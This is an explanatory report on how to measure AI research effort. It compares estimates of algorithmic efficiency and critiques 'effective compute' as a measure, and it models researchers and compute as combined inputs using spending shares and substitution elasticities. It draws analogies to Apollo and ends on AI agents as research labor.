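The direct way to measure efficiency is to pick a score and track how much compute it takes to reach it over time. Hernandez and Brown did this in 2020 for AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012. According to Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, they found that the compute needed to match AlexNet had fallen 44-fold, a doubling of efficiency every 16 months. The result depends on the score chosen. Efficiency looks unimportant if the score is easy, because early methods could reach it with a little more compute. But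 early methods might have needed an enormous amount of compute to reach a hard score, in which case efficiency seems to explain almost all the progress.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, applies the same idea to language models. Entrants race to train a small model on eight NVIDIA H100 chips until it predicts text as well as a version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. *Evidence on AI R&D progress from NanoGPT* reports that 36 contributors cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes between May 2024 and March 2026, a 31-fold improvement. Because the hardware is fixed, most of the speedup should come from using fewer operations. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* confirms that the estimated FLOP fell roughly in proportion to the time.

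Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's level fell 700-fold over the longer period from 2019 to 2026, an average of about 2.5-fold a year. A model of this size is tiny by current standards, but some of the contest's methods have worked at much larger scales. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives the example of Muon, a procedure for adjusting a model's parameters during training. The developers of the large models GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2 adopted it.

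### Estimates for larger models

Nobody retrains large models for a contest, so researchers have to infer efficiency from models that companies have released. They need an estimate of each model's training compute, a measure of its capability and its release date.

The standard earlier estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), who estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that the compute needed for a given performance fell about threefold a year. They started from a known formula that relates a model's prediction errors to its size and the amount of text it trained on. They assumed that better methods have the same effect as extra size and extra text, and that this effect grows at a steady rate, then found the rate that best fits models from 2012 to 2023. The estimate covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out later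 training on conversations and tasks.

In December 2025, Epoch AI and Google DeepMind researchers published a broader estimate. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale, then fitted the equation

*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

where *C* is a model's capability, *F* its training compute, *k* the gain from more compute and *b* the quality of its methods. To find *k*, they compared models that Meta had trained with the same recipe but different amounts of compute, in three generations of its Llama series. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, a year.

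The same month, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, published a much higher figure. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher took a series of scores on a widely used index of ten tests. For each score, he drew a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them. The compute needed to reach a score fell 16-fold a year on the median line, and nearly 60-fold a year on an average weighted by his own judgment.

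Anson Ho, the lead author of *Algorithmic progress in language models* and the Rosetta Stone paper, reviewed all of this in February 2026 in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. His best guess, including the later stages of training, is about tenfold a year, though he says this guess might change from one day to the next.

| Estimate | What it covers | Fall in compute needed, per year | Range |
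|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | Small model at GPT-2's level, 2019–2026 | 2.5× (from 700× in total) | not given |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5–64× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Most capable models | 6× | 1–50× |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Ho's judgment, all training | 10× | 2–50× |
| MIRI | Catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 | 16× or 60× | 2–200× around an overall view of 20× |

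### Why they disagree

The MIRI figure is high mainly because it measures something different, namely how fast the compute that followers need to match an existing capability falls. Followers can train on the output of the leading model, a technique called distillation, and they know in advance that the goal is achievable. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with 3 percent of the training compute. Distillation doesn't show that anyone could have built the teacher with less compute, and the followers' totals usually omit the compute that went into the teacher.

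Models that use compute inefficiently also inflate the estimated rate when they are the first to reach a score. Scher points out that Grok 3 was the first model in his data to reach one of the scores, and that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less compute. His method gives an improvement of 30,000-fold a year at that score, although nobody had discovered a tenfold efficiency gain in that week. Dropping Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, another suspect model, leaves the median at 16-fold and lowers the weighted average to 44-fold, so these two models are not the whole explanation.

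The Rosetta Stone estimate depends heavily on *k*, which comes from only twelve models. The first two Llama generations imply yearly improvements of 5-fold and 4-fold, while Llama 3.1, where extra compute seemed to help less, implies 20-fold. When compute explains less of the progress, the equation attributes more of it to better methods. The Rosetta Stone paper describes the Llama 3.1 result as suspicious but found no strong reason to exclude it.

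The 2024 estimate wrongly assumes that every developer's methods were equally good at any given time. Ho reports that one critic, Parker Whitfill, thinks the true growth could be as much as nine times slower for this reason.

All the estimates also treat efficiency as one number that applies at any scale. Gundlach and other researchers tested this by comparing the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer needed 6.3 times less compute at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. Their experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, far less than a modern training run uses, so the exact figures may not hold for large models. But if efficiency rises with scale, some of the progress that seems to come steadily from new ideas comes from using more compute with a few old ones.

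Finally, Ho thinks much of the efficiency gain comes from better training data, which developers spend billions of dollars on, so better methods may not be the main cause. When a developer spends more to buy better data, the result appears in the estimates as improved efficiency.

The compute needed for a given capability probably falls several-fold each year, but a more precise figure would be hard to defend.

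### What is known about 2026 models

Physical compute should be easier to measure than algorithmic efficiency, but for recent models it is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues write that data on training compute since 2024 are scarce, and they ask AI companies to publish them. Without those data, anyone estimating the effective compute of a 2026 model has to multiply two uncertain numbers.

There is especially little public information about how much compute the later stages of training use. Developers now use a great deal for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training program rewards good results. Most of Scher's compute figures cover pretraining only. He thinks this makes little difference for most of his models, with the exception of Grok 4, which used a lot of compute in later training.

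Outsiders know more about the total stock of chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that the world's AI computing capacity is growing about 3.3-fold a year. If training runs grew 4.5-fold a year, their share of that capacity would grow by about a third each year, so the long trend in training compute can't continue indefinitely unless chip production speeds up. The trend may already have slowed. Ho wrote in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

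### Does capability follow compute?

The main argument for measuring effort in compute is that capability has followed it more closely than it has followed the number of researchers. The best evidence is the comparison of models within a Llama generation that Ho and colleagues used to estimate *k*. These models share a recipe and presumably a team, so headcount can't explain why the larger ones are more capable. On these figures, a tenfold increase in compute adds about 0.39 units of capability, as much as the best models gain in eight months.

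Cunningham and colleagues report that, across all models, capability has risen in nearly a straight line with the logarithm of training compute over many orders of magnitude. Their slope implies a gain of about 15 points on Epoch AI's capability index for every tenfold increase in compute. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025.

This second piece of evidence is weaker than it looks because compute, spending and staff have all grown at fairly steady percentage rates, so capability would make a nearly straight line against the logarithm of any of them. Frontier developers' headcounts, for example, grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. A forecaster can separate the effects of these inputs only when the inputs diverge.

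In the year to early 2026, training compute barely grew, while capability kept rising and developers kept hiring. Total research compute may have tracked effort better, since Anthropic's spending on it rose almost fivefold over a similar period. Neither comparison is conclusive, but together they suggest that the size of the largest training run is a poor guide to effort.

### Counting a result as an input

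Effective compute seems to fix this by counting better methods, which can make up for a stalled training run. Those methods are part of what the effort produced, so effective compute measures some of the result as well as the effort.

As Cunningham and colleagues explain, researchers usually can't observe efficiency directly, so they calculate it as the growth in capability that compute doesn't explain. If a developer used compute *F*, and base-year methods would have needed *F*₀ to reach the same capability, then efficiency is *F*₀/*F*. Multiplying efficiency by *F* gives *F*₀, so the compute the developer actually used cancels out.

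Suppose two laboratories build equally good models that would have taken 15 × 10²⁴ FLOP to match with base-year methods. The first uses 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the second uses 10²⁴, so their efficiencies relative to base-year methods are 3 and 15. Both have an effective compute of 15 × 10²⁴ FLOP, although the first used five times as much computing. Effective compute calculated this way is capability in different units, so it predicts capability perfectly but doesn't measure input.

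A forecaster could avoid the circularity by taking the efficiency estimate from a separate source, such as the speedrun, but researchers would still have produced that efficiency. METR (2026) estimates that a further 1 percent improvement in the speedrun costs very roughly $2,500 of human labor. Including the improvement in effective compute counts the product of that labor as additional effort. Developers also get some efficiency almost free from papers that other people publish.

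Effective compute is a reasonable measure of input if efficiency stays at its starting value for the whole period. Methods that exist at the start of a year are tools for that year's work, as an engine designed in 1960 was a tool for a rocket engineer in 1965, so a forecaster can count them as input and count only new methods as progress. The usual practice is to let efficiency grow during the period, which counts the year's discoveries as both input and progress.

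Multiplying algorithmic efficiency (*A*) by compute also implies that the two grow independently. A commenter on the forum post *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argues that most of the clever ideas would never have appeared without cheaper computing, because researchers could not have afforded the trial and error behind them. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme form of this dependence, in which new methods help only a developer with enough compute to use them. Capability then equals compute multiplied by the smaller of *A* and compute. If compute is 5, raising *A* from 5 to 100 leaves capability unchanged, whereas ordinary effective compute would rise twentyfold.

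### Computing for customers

Physical compute is at least an input, but much of it has little to do with AGI. Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI in 2024, with its research share divided further by a figure that Cunningham and colleagues quote, come to roughly:

| Use of OpenAI's compute, 2024 | Spending | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Serving users | $2 billion | 29% |
| Experiments and unreleased models | $4.5 billion | 64% |
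| Final training of released models | $0.5 billion | 7% |

A measure of effort based on total compute would rise whenever a chatbot became more popular, while one based on the training of released models would miss over nine tenths of the compute. Customers' use contributes to research indirectly, through revenue and through data that can improve later models, but it is not itself research.

### What "effective thrust" would count

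Computing was a small part of Apollo's cost, so compute can't measure the program's effort. One could argue that each project has its own characteristic input, and that Apollo's was thrust, the force a rocket's engines produce. The closest parallel to effective compute would be thrust multiplied by the payload that each unit of thrust can lift.

Suppose an early rocket with 1 million pounds of thrust puts 10 tons into orbit, and a later one with 5 million pounds puts up 150 tons. Thrust has grown fivefold and payload per pound of thrust threefold, so effective thrust has grown fifteenfold, the same as payload. Multiplying thrust by payload per pound of thrust cancels the thrust and leaves the payload, just as the physical input cancels out of effective compute and leaves the result.

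Effective thrust would also distort the program's history. Launch vehicles accounted for little more than a third of Apollo's spending, so the measure would leave out most of it, including the money spent on the lunar module. It would be zero for the Saturn V in 1966, when Apollo's spending peaked, because the rocket first flew in 1967. In 1962 NASA decided to leave the main spacecraft in lunar orbit and send down only a small lander, so a single Saturn V could launch the whole mission. If efficiency meant the thrust needed per landing, this decision would count as a large increase in effort, though it took a modest amount of engineers' time.

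Physical thrust would be a real input, but on its own it would be a poor measure of Apollo's effort. Apollo's closest equivalent to an AI experiment was probably a ground test firing of an engine, and the number of seconds its engines ran would not be a sensible measure of the program's effort either.

### Counting only experiments

A better reply to the objections is to count only the physical compute that developers use for experiments, without adjusting for efficiency. This measure excludes the compute used to serve customers and doesn't count the results of research as effort. Whitfill and Wu similarly treat research compute as a separate input from the compute that trains and runs finished models.

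Outsiders know even less about experiments than about training runs. Whitfill and Wu assume that research compute is a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that, for the same company and year, compute for experiments was about nine times compute for final training runs. The two ratios differ by a factor of 27, probably in part because the two sources separate research from training differently. A constant error of this size would not affect estimates of growth, but it would ruin a comparison between companies that separate the two differently.

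A given number of operations also may not represent the same effort from year to year. Some ideas work in small models and fail in large ones, so researchers need experiments close to the size of the best current model. If a developer's research compute and its largest training run both grow fivefold, its effort has grown fivefold measured in operations, but it can run no more full-size experiments than before. Whitfill and Wu note that better algorithms don't change this, because they increase the effective compute of experiments and training runs by the same factor.

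## Combining researchers and compute in one measure

Experimental compute and the number of researchers each measure only part of the effort, since AI research needs both people to design experiments and chips to run them. Economists combine inputs like these using a production function, a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. For AI research, the formula combines labor and experimental compute into a single number, called research input, that measures how much useful research the two support together.

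The formula has to specify how far researchers and compute can replace each other. Researchers who choose experiments more carefully may need to run fewer of them. A laboratory with plenty of chips can test ideas that one with fewer chips would have to rule out on paper. But researchers eventually have to try their ideas on a model, and hiring more of them doesn't remove that step.

### The formula

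Whitfill and Wu use a form that is common in economics:

*F*(*K*, *L*) = (*γK*ʳ + (1 − *γ*)*L*ʳ)¹ᐟʳ, with *r* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

- *F* is research input (not training compute, as in the earlier capability equation).
- *K* is experimental compute, relative to its starting level.
- *L* is research labor, also relative to its starting level.
- *γ* (gamma) is the weight on compute, between 0 and 1, and labor gets the rest.
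- *σ* (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which describes how readily one input replaces the other.

Doubling both inputs doubles research input, before any parallelization penalty. If researchers' pay rises 1 percent relative to the price of compute, a firm that minimizes its costs raises its compute per researcher by *σ* percent, where *σ* is the elasticity of substitution. When *σ* is above 1, compute and labor are substitutes, and the firm spends a growing share of its budget on whichever input has become cheaper. When *σ* is below 1, they are complements, and the share of the cheaper input falls. At 1, the shares stay constant, and the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas form, *K* to the power *γ* times *L* to the power 1 − *γ*. At 0, the firm must use the two in fixed proportions, like drivers and trucks.

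Suppose researchers and compute have equal weights, the number of researchers stays the same and compute rises tenfold. At an elasticity of 2.58, *r* is 0.612. Ten to the power 0.612 is 4.1, the average of 4.1 and 1 is 2.55, and 2.55 to the power 1/0.612 is 4.6, so the combined measure rises by a factor of 4.6.

| Elasticity | 10 percent more compute | 10 times the compute | 100 times the compute |
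|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 1.05 | 4.6 | 35 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.05 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute hardly matters when one of them rises by 10 percent, unless they must be used in fixed proportions, but it matters more than anything else in the formula when one rises a hundredfold.

If the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute is below 1, increasing only one of them can raise research input only up to a ceiling. At an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, even unlimited compute can only double research input. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers the reverse case, in which AI systems supply unlimited labor and compute stays fixed. With *r* at −0.2, an elasticity of about 0.83, the pace of software progress rises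 at most about 30-fold. At 0.89 and equal weights, the ceiling would be about 270-fold. An error of 0.06 in the elasticity therefore changes the ceiling by a factor of eight or nine, and Forethought quotes Epoch AI researchers who knew of no good estimate of the elasticity.

### When dollars are a sound summary

Nobody can observe *γ* directly, but it can be inferred from a firm's budget. If a laboratory's last $1 million of compute added more to its research than its last $1 million of pay, it should move money from pay to compute until the last million spent on each adds the same amount.

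Once another dollar adds the same research input whether the laboratory spends it on compute or pay, each input's weight is its share of spending. If the laboratory spends $75 million on compute and $25 million on pay, and another $1 million on either would add one unit of research input, then with constant returns its total research input is 100 units. One percent more compute costs $0.75 million and adds 0.75 units, or 0.75 percent. One percent more staff adds 0.25 percent. Cunningham and colleagues prove the general case and show that research input grows at the average rate of its inputs, weighted by spending shares. This equals the growth of total spending minus the growth of input prices.

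Dollars can be a sound summary of effort if adjusted by an index of the prices the laboratory itself pays. No ready-made index will work, because compute gets cheaper while researchers do not.

Anthropic's accounts are enough for a rough trial of a combined measure. The estimate of 2025 research pay below assumes that cash pay per employee was the same in both years and that two thirds of the staff did research.

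| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | $1.2 billion | $5.93 billion | 4.9× |
| Research pay | about $0.4 billion | $2.06 billion | 5.0× |
| Researcher-years | about 400 | 1,100 | 2.7× |
| Compute's share of the two | 75% | 74% | none |

Anthropic's research budget grew fivefold. Pay per researcher rose almost 1.9-fold, which, at a weight of 0.26, raised the average price of research inputs by about 18 percent. Research input therefore grew about 4.2-fold if a dollar bought as much computation in both years. If a dollar bought 49 percent more computation in the later year, in line with the trend in chip prices, research input grew about 5.7-fold.

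The shares are reliable weights only for small changes. In the example with an elasticity of 2.58, compute's weight starts at 0.5, but after compute rises tenfold, an extra 1 percent of compute adds 0.8 percent to research input. With an elasticity of 0.5, it adds only 0.09 percent. Compute's share at Anthropic barely moved while the company's compute spending grew fivefold, which is some evidence that the weights can hold over larger changes, but only from one company in one year.

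The argument also assumes that the firm can buy as much of each input as it wants at the going price. In 2026 Anthropic was short of compute. If it couldn't get chips it would have paid for, the last dollar it spent on compute was worth more than the last dollar it spent on pay, and 74 percent understates the weight of compute. Cunningham and colleagues write that even when firms don't minimize costs, the shares still reflect what a firm believes about its inputs.

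### How much weight compute gets

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, use spending shares this way for OpenAI. They guess that compute accounted for 59 to 75 percent of its research spending and settle on 67 percent. From 2022 to 2025 its compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff 2.3-fold, so research input grew about 3.2-fold a year. The compute figure is based on spending, so it probably understates the growth in computation.

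In *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, a study of academic research, Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022) found a smaller weight. They used data on 151 image-recognition models published between 2012 and 2021, rather than budgets, and recorded each model's compute and its improvement over the model that other researchers treated as the standard at the time. To measure each team's skill, they trained a neural network on the publication records of the people who wrote 49,251 machine-learning papers, to predict a paper's citations and the quality of the journal or conference that would accept it. The network summarized each team in one number, which predicted these outcomes four to five times as well as the usual proxies, such as earlier citations.

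They then estimated how much faster progress was in papers with more compute or more skilled teams. Across the two tasks they studied, classifying images and locating objects in them, 1 percent more compute was associated with 0.15 to 0.18 percent faster progress, and 1 percent more human skill with 0.28 to 0.30 percent. For a firm minimizing its costs, compute's share would be the compute figure divided by the sum of the two figures. This share ranged from 29 to 44 percent across all their models.

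For comparison, they calculate that equipment and software account for 3 to 20 percent of research spending in American university science and engineering, so deep learning was already much more capital-intensive than ordinary research before the chatbot era.

The design has an advantage over studies of trends because it compares papers from the same year. Compute, staff and spending all grow together over time, but two teams publishing in the same year can have very different amounts of compute. The design's weakness is that a paper reports the compute used for the model it presents, and probably little of what the team used on failed attempts. If failures use most of the compute in academic laboratories too, the true share could be higher.

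The lowest weight on computing is 0.20, which Douglas and Verstyuk took from payroll data. They regard it as an upper bound because it counts all non-pay spending, including energy, as computing. Their model predicts slower progress than AI has made on standard tests, where scores have doubled every two and a half to three years. One reason may be that they assume AI's share of all computing stayed constant. That share almost certainly rose, since NVIDIA's revenue grew from 3 percent of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18 percent in 2022.

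These weights imply very different gains from a tenfold rise in compute with the same staff, even if everyone agrees on an elasticity of 1:

| Estimate | What it covers | Weight on compute | Gain from 10 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Douglas and Verstyuk | American research organizations | 0.20 | 1.6× |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | Published image-recognition research | 0.29–0.44 | 1.9–2.8× |
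| Ho and Whitfill | OpenAI | 0.59–0.75 | 3.9–5.6× |
| Anthropic's accounts | First half of 2026 | 0.74 | 5.5× |

A university group and a developer with billions of dollars of chips do different kinds of research, which probably explains why the estimates differ. The weight for developers should therefore come from evidence about developers. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes a researcher on Google's Gemini models, who guessed that the program would be "maybe five times faster with 10 times more compute". At an elasticity of 1, that implies a compute weight of 0.70. The remark was offhand, however, and concerned the program's speed, which may not rise in step with research input.

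### Two estimates of the elasticity

Besiroglu and colleagues also estimated the elasticity and found values tightly clustered around 1. Their method uses an approximation that is most accurate near 1, so it would be less reliable if the true value were far from 1. Anthropic's figures give about 1, because compute per researcher rose by a factor of 1.8 while pay relative to the price of compute rose by a factor of almost 1.9. That calculation depends on every assumption in the table above.

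Whitfill and Wu made the most direct attempt to measure the elasticity at the leading developers, and they got two incompatible estimates. They studied OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, Anthropic from 2022 to 2024, and DeepSeek in 2023 and 2024. Each observation is one firm in one year. They report 27 observations, although the periods they list add up to 25.

They calculated the ratio of pay to the price of compute for each firm and year, then measured how compute per employee changed with it. The slope of this relationship on a logarithmic scale is the elasticity. In this first model, it was 2.58, which would make compute and labor strong substitutes. The standard error was 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for errors in the data.

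The second model replaces compute with the number of experiments a developer can run near the size of its largest model. Whitfill and Wu write this number as *x* times research compute divided by training compute, where *x* allows for learning from smaller runs. If an experiment at a thousandth of full size is as informative as a full-size one, *x* is 1,000. The estimated elasticity was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, or 0.42 after allowing for data errors. A negative elasticity is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that researchers and compute are used in fixed proportions.

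An invented case shows how the same history can support both answers. Suppose pay stays constant while the price of computation halves, and developers respond by using six times as much research compute per employee. This large shift toward the cheaper input implies an elasticity of about 2.6. Now suppose that their largest training runs also grew eightfold over the period. A full-size experiment needs eight times the computation at half the price, so it costs four times as much as before. With six times the compute, each employee can run three quarters as many full-size experiments. A drop of only a quarter after a fourfold price increase implies an elasticity of about 0.2.

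The choice between the models therefore depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, treats this as a key disagreement in the debate about whether AI could rapidly improve itself. The evidence is mixed. Muon's gains in small models carried over to large ones, but the transformer's advantage over older designs was much smaller at small scale, so a laboratory limited to small experiments might have underrated it.

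Whitfill and Wu see advantages in each model. The first rests on somewhat better data. But if it were correct, adding training compute to the calculation should not have changed the elasticity, which instead fell from 2.58 to about zero. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, later called the findings inconclusive.

### How weak the data are

The least reliable number is research compute, which Whitfill and Wu assume is one third of training compute for every firm in every year. In the first model, this assumption causes little error if the true ratio stayed constant, whatever its value.

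The assumption nearly invalidates the second model. It makes the number of full-size experiments the same for every firm in every year, so the calculation has to estimate how that number responds even though it never changes. Whitfill and Wu warn that the estimate could be badly wrong for this reason. Training compute also appears on both sides of their equation, which helps explain why the model accounts for 98 percent of the variation and makes the close fit weak evidence that the model is right.

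The other inputs are rough as well. Besides the headcounts, which don't separate researchers from other staff, these are the main gaps:

- Reliable pay data exist only for DeepMind up to 2023 and for OpenAI from 2016 to 2018. The rest comes from job postings, salary websites and news reports, with an assumption that salary is 40 percent of total pay.
- The price of compute is a rental rate for the chips each firm was probably using, and the exact mix is a guess.
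- In years when a firm released no major model, they assume that it used as much training compute as the year before.

They repeated both calculations in several ways:

| Version | First model (compute) | Second model (full-size experiments) |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onward only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Leaving out 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different method for compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
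| Using local wages to isolate changes in pay | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar in every case. That is true of the second model, but in the fifth row the first model's estimate falls below 1, so a different treatment of one price is enough to change researchers and compute from substitutes to mild complements. The second model's stable results are less reassuring than they look, because the tabulated checks vary only the sample, the price of compute and the treatment of pay. Whitfill and Wu also mention changing how they calculate research compute, but they don't tabulate the results of that check.

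Better counts of labor would be hard to get even with the developers' help, because ideas spread between firms and fields. Ho and Whitfill give the example of residual connections, a component of the transformer that came largely from computer vision research. A count of language-model researchers leaves out those vision researchers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues more generally that a narrow count of labor misses such contributions, while a broad one includes people who made none. It adds that the existing estimates cover a period when compute grew rapidly throughout, so they provide little evidence about a developer whose staff grows while its compute stays constant.

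An experiment would be more convincing than more statistics. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing what they discover, though only a few companies could afford to do this near full scale. Cunningham and colleagues propose a much cheaper substitute: asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. At an elasticity of 1 and Anthropic's weights, doubling researchers would raise research input by about 20 percent, doubling compute by about 67 percent, and doubling both by 100 percent. If the managers said that neither doubling alone would help much, the elasticity would be close to zero.

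In the meantime, theorists have to assume a value. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes an elasticity between 0 and 1 among research tasks, and mentions that experimental compute could be a strong complement to labor. For measuring effort over a year or two, 1 is a reasonable working value because it lies between the two extreme estimates and agrees with the image-recognition study. It would be a poor basis for predicting the effect of a thousandfold increase in one input while the other stays fixed.

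### Which input was scarce in Apollo

Apollo's engineers used test stands to find out whether a design worked before a crew depended on it, much as AI researchers use small training runs to find out whether a new method works. A flight test was closer to a full-size training run, because it was expensive and tested all the parts together.

Apollo also had a similar problem of scale. The first stage of the Saturn V used F-1 engines, which were far larger than earlier American engines, and their combustion could become violently unstable. Experience with smaller engines didn't solve this, so engineers set off small explosives inside full-size engines as they fired, to see whether combustion would become stable again. In the second model, *x* was low for this problem.

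NASA had more room to substitute other work for flight tests. The cautious approach was to fly one new stage at a time, with dummy stages on top. In 1963 NASA decided instead to fly every stage of the Saturn V live from the first launch, replacing a series of flights with ground tests and engineers' time. The third launch, in December 1968, took a crew to lunar orbit. The elasticity of substitution between flight tests and other work was evidently well above zero, at least for an organization prepared to accept the risk.

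Some argue that one should measure effort by the scarce input, meaning the one that holds up progress. This is right if two inputs must be used in fixed proportions, because more of the plentiful one then adds nothing. In Apollo the scarce input seems to have changed. NASA could not test-fire Saturn V stages until it had built the stands, so it spent heavily on construction in the early 1960s. Once the stands were ready, a second set would have helped little, and the remaining work of designing, building, testing and fixing the vehicles mostly took people. The Mississippi Test Facility was indispensable, but it cost only about 1 percent as much as Apollo.

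Spending shares are weaker evidence for Apollo than for AI developers, because contractors reimbursed for their costs had little reason to find the cheapest mix of inputs. Still, NASA's land, buildings and equipment came to about 14 percent of its commitments by mid-1968, within the range for American university science today. The number of scientists and engineers on NASA's programs grew 8.5-fold from 1960 to 1966. With a 14 percent weight on capital and an elasticity of 1, research input would have grown 6.3-fold if NASA's facilities had not grown at all, and 8.5-fold if they had grown as fast as the staff. A count of people therefore captures most of the growth in Apollo's effort. At Anthropic, the 2.7-fold growth in staff would by itself have raised research input by only about 30 percent.

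Inference Magazine argues that the scarce input in AI is compute for experiments, not researchers. Anthropic's shortage of chips supports the claim that compute is scarce. But developers would not pay researchers well over a million dollars a year each if researchers were plentiful, so counting both inputs is safer.

The combined measure gives a project's growth relative to its own starting point, in units specific to that project. Research input on NASA's programs grew by roughly 36 to 43 percent a year from 1960 to 1966, while Anthropic's more than quadrupled in a single year. Even with better data, the formula couldn't show which of the two was larger, because its only exchange rate between a test firing and a training run is their prices.

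## When computing does the researchers' work

The formula for research input treats researchers and compute as separate purchases. That suits Apollo, where test stands couldn't replace engineers, and until recently it suited AI. Whitfill and Wu assumed that AI systems contributed no research labor before 2025, though they considered 2024 borderline. Since then, developers have begun running their finished models as agents, programs that carry out a task in many steps, such as writing code, running it and correcting the errors. When agents do research, their work is AI labor, which the developer pays for as inference compute.

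The same chips can run an experiment that a person designed or a model that does some of the designing. Moving chips from one use to the other changes how much research gets done, but not the developer's spending, headcount or total compute.

Researchers move chips between uses. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that new security rules restricted work on its Astra model in August 2026. In the following week, computing for Astra-class models in one kind of training fell by 59 percent, but researchers used other models more, which offset about 85 percent of the drop.

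### Counting AI researchers

Whitfill and Wu imagine an AI system that can fully replace a human researcher. Total research labor is then

*L* = *H* + *A* · *K* / *c*

- *L* is total research labor, measured in researchers.
- *H* is the number of human researchers.
- *K* is the inference compute that the developer uses for research (not experimental compute, as in the earlier formula).
- *A* is algorithmic efficiency, starting at 1. If it doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers.
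- *c* is the compute that one AI researcher needs when *A* is 1.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a laboratory has 1,000 researchers and uses 100,000 chips to run AI researchers. Each chip sustains 10¹⁵ operations a second, so *K* is 10²⁰ operations a second. If one AI researcher needs 10¹⁷ operations a second, or 100 chips, the laboratory can run 1,000 AI researchers at once.

| Case | Human researchers | AI researchers | Total |
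|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Efficiency triples | 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 |
| Each AI researcher needs 1,000 chips | 1,000 | 100 | 1,100 |
| Each AI researcher needs 10 chips | 1,000 | 10,000 | 11,000 |

In the second row, the laboratory's labor doubles although it has hired nobody and bought no chips. The efficiency that matters here is that of running models, not training them, and it could plausibly triple in one year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that the inference compute needed for a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science fell about 3.2-fold a year, with a range of 1.5 to 6.8.

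Chips that run AI researchers could have run experiments instead. Suppose a laboratory has 200,000 chips, all running experiments, and moves 40,000 of them to AI researchers. Assume an elasticity of 1 and use Anthropic's spending shares as weights (74 percent compute, 26 percent labor). If *c*, the number of chips each AI researcher needs, is 100, the laboratory gains 400 researchers and its research input falls by about 7 percent. If *c* is 10, it gains 4,000 researchers and its research input rises by about 29 percent. Moving any chips raises research input only if *c* is below about 70.

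### When agents can do only part of the job

*Efficiency vs Capability* drops the strong assumption of perfect substitution by dividing research into many tasks, of which AI can do only some. The tasks are complements, so extra work on one can't fully make up for neglecting another. If agents can do a large enough share of the tasks, total labor is the sum of people and AI researchers, as in Whitfill and Wu's formula. Below that share, the tasks that only people can do limit how much research gets done.

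The table applies the paper's formula, with its baseline elasticity of 0.61, to a laboratory with 1,000 human researchers. It shows how many researchers the combined workforce is equivalent to.

| Share of tasks AI can do | With 3,000 AI researchers | With 30,000 AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,640 | 1,740 |
| 50% | 3,150 | 5,000 |
| 80% | 4,000 | 19,400 |
| Simple sum | 4,000 | 31,000 |

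If AI can do only a fifth of the tasks, ten times as many AI agents add 100 researchers' worth of work. The number of agents is therefore a poor measure of effort unless one also knows what they can do.

The paper uses "effective compute" for the number of AI researchers, calculated as inference compute multiplied by the efficiency of running models and measured in researcher-equivalents. This is easy to confuse with the usual sense of the term, which is based on training compute. Tripling effective compute in the paper's sense gives a developer three times as many AI workers of the same quality, while tripling it in the usual sense gives a better model. Whitfill and Wu also use the term for inference, but for *A* · *K* alone, before dividing by *c*.

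The paper's version has the same weakness as the usual one, because part of its growth results from research. It also leaves out experimental compute, so it measures AI labor and not the whole research effort.

### What developers report

Developers have started publishing figures on how much research their AI systems do. All of the figures in this part are self-reported.

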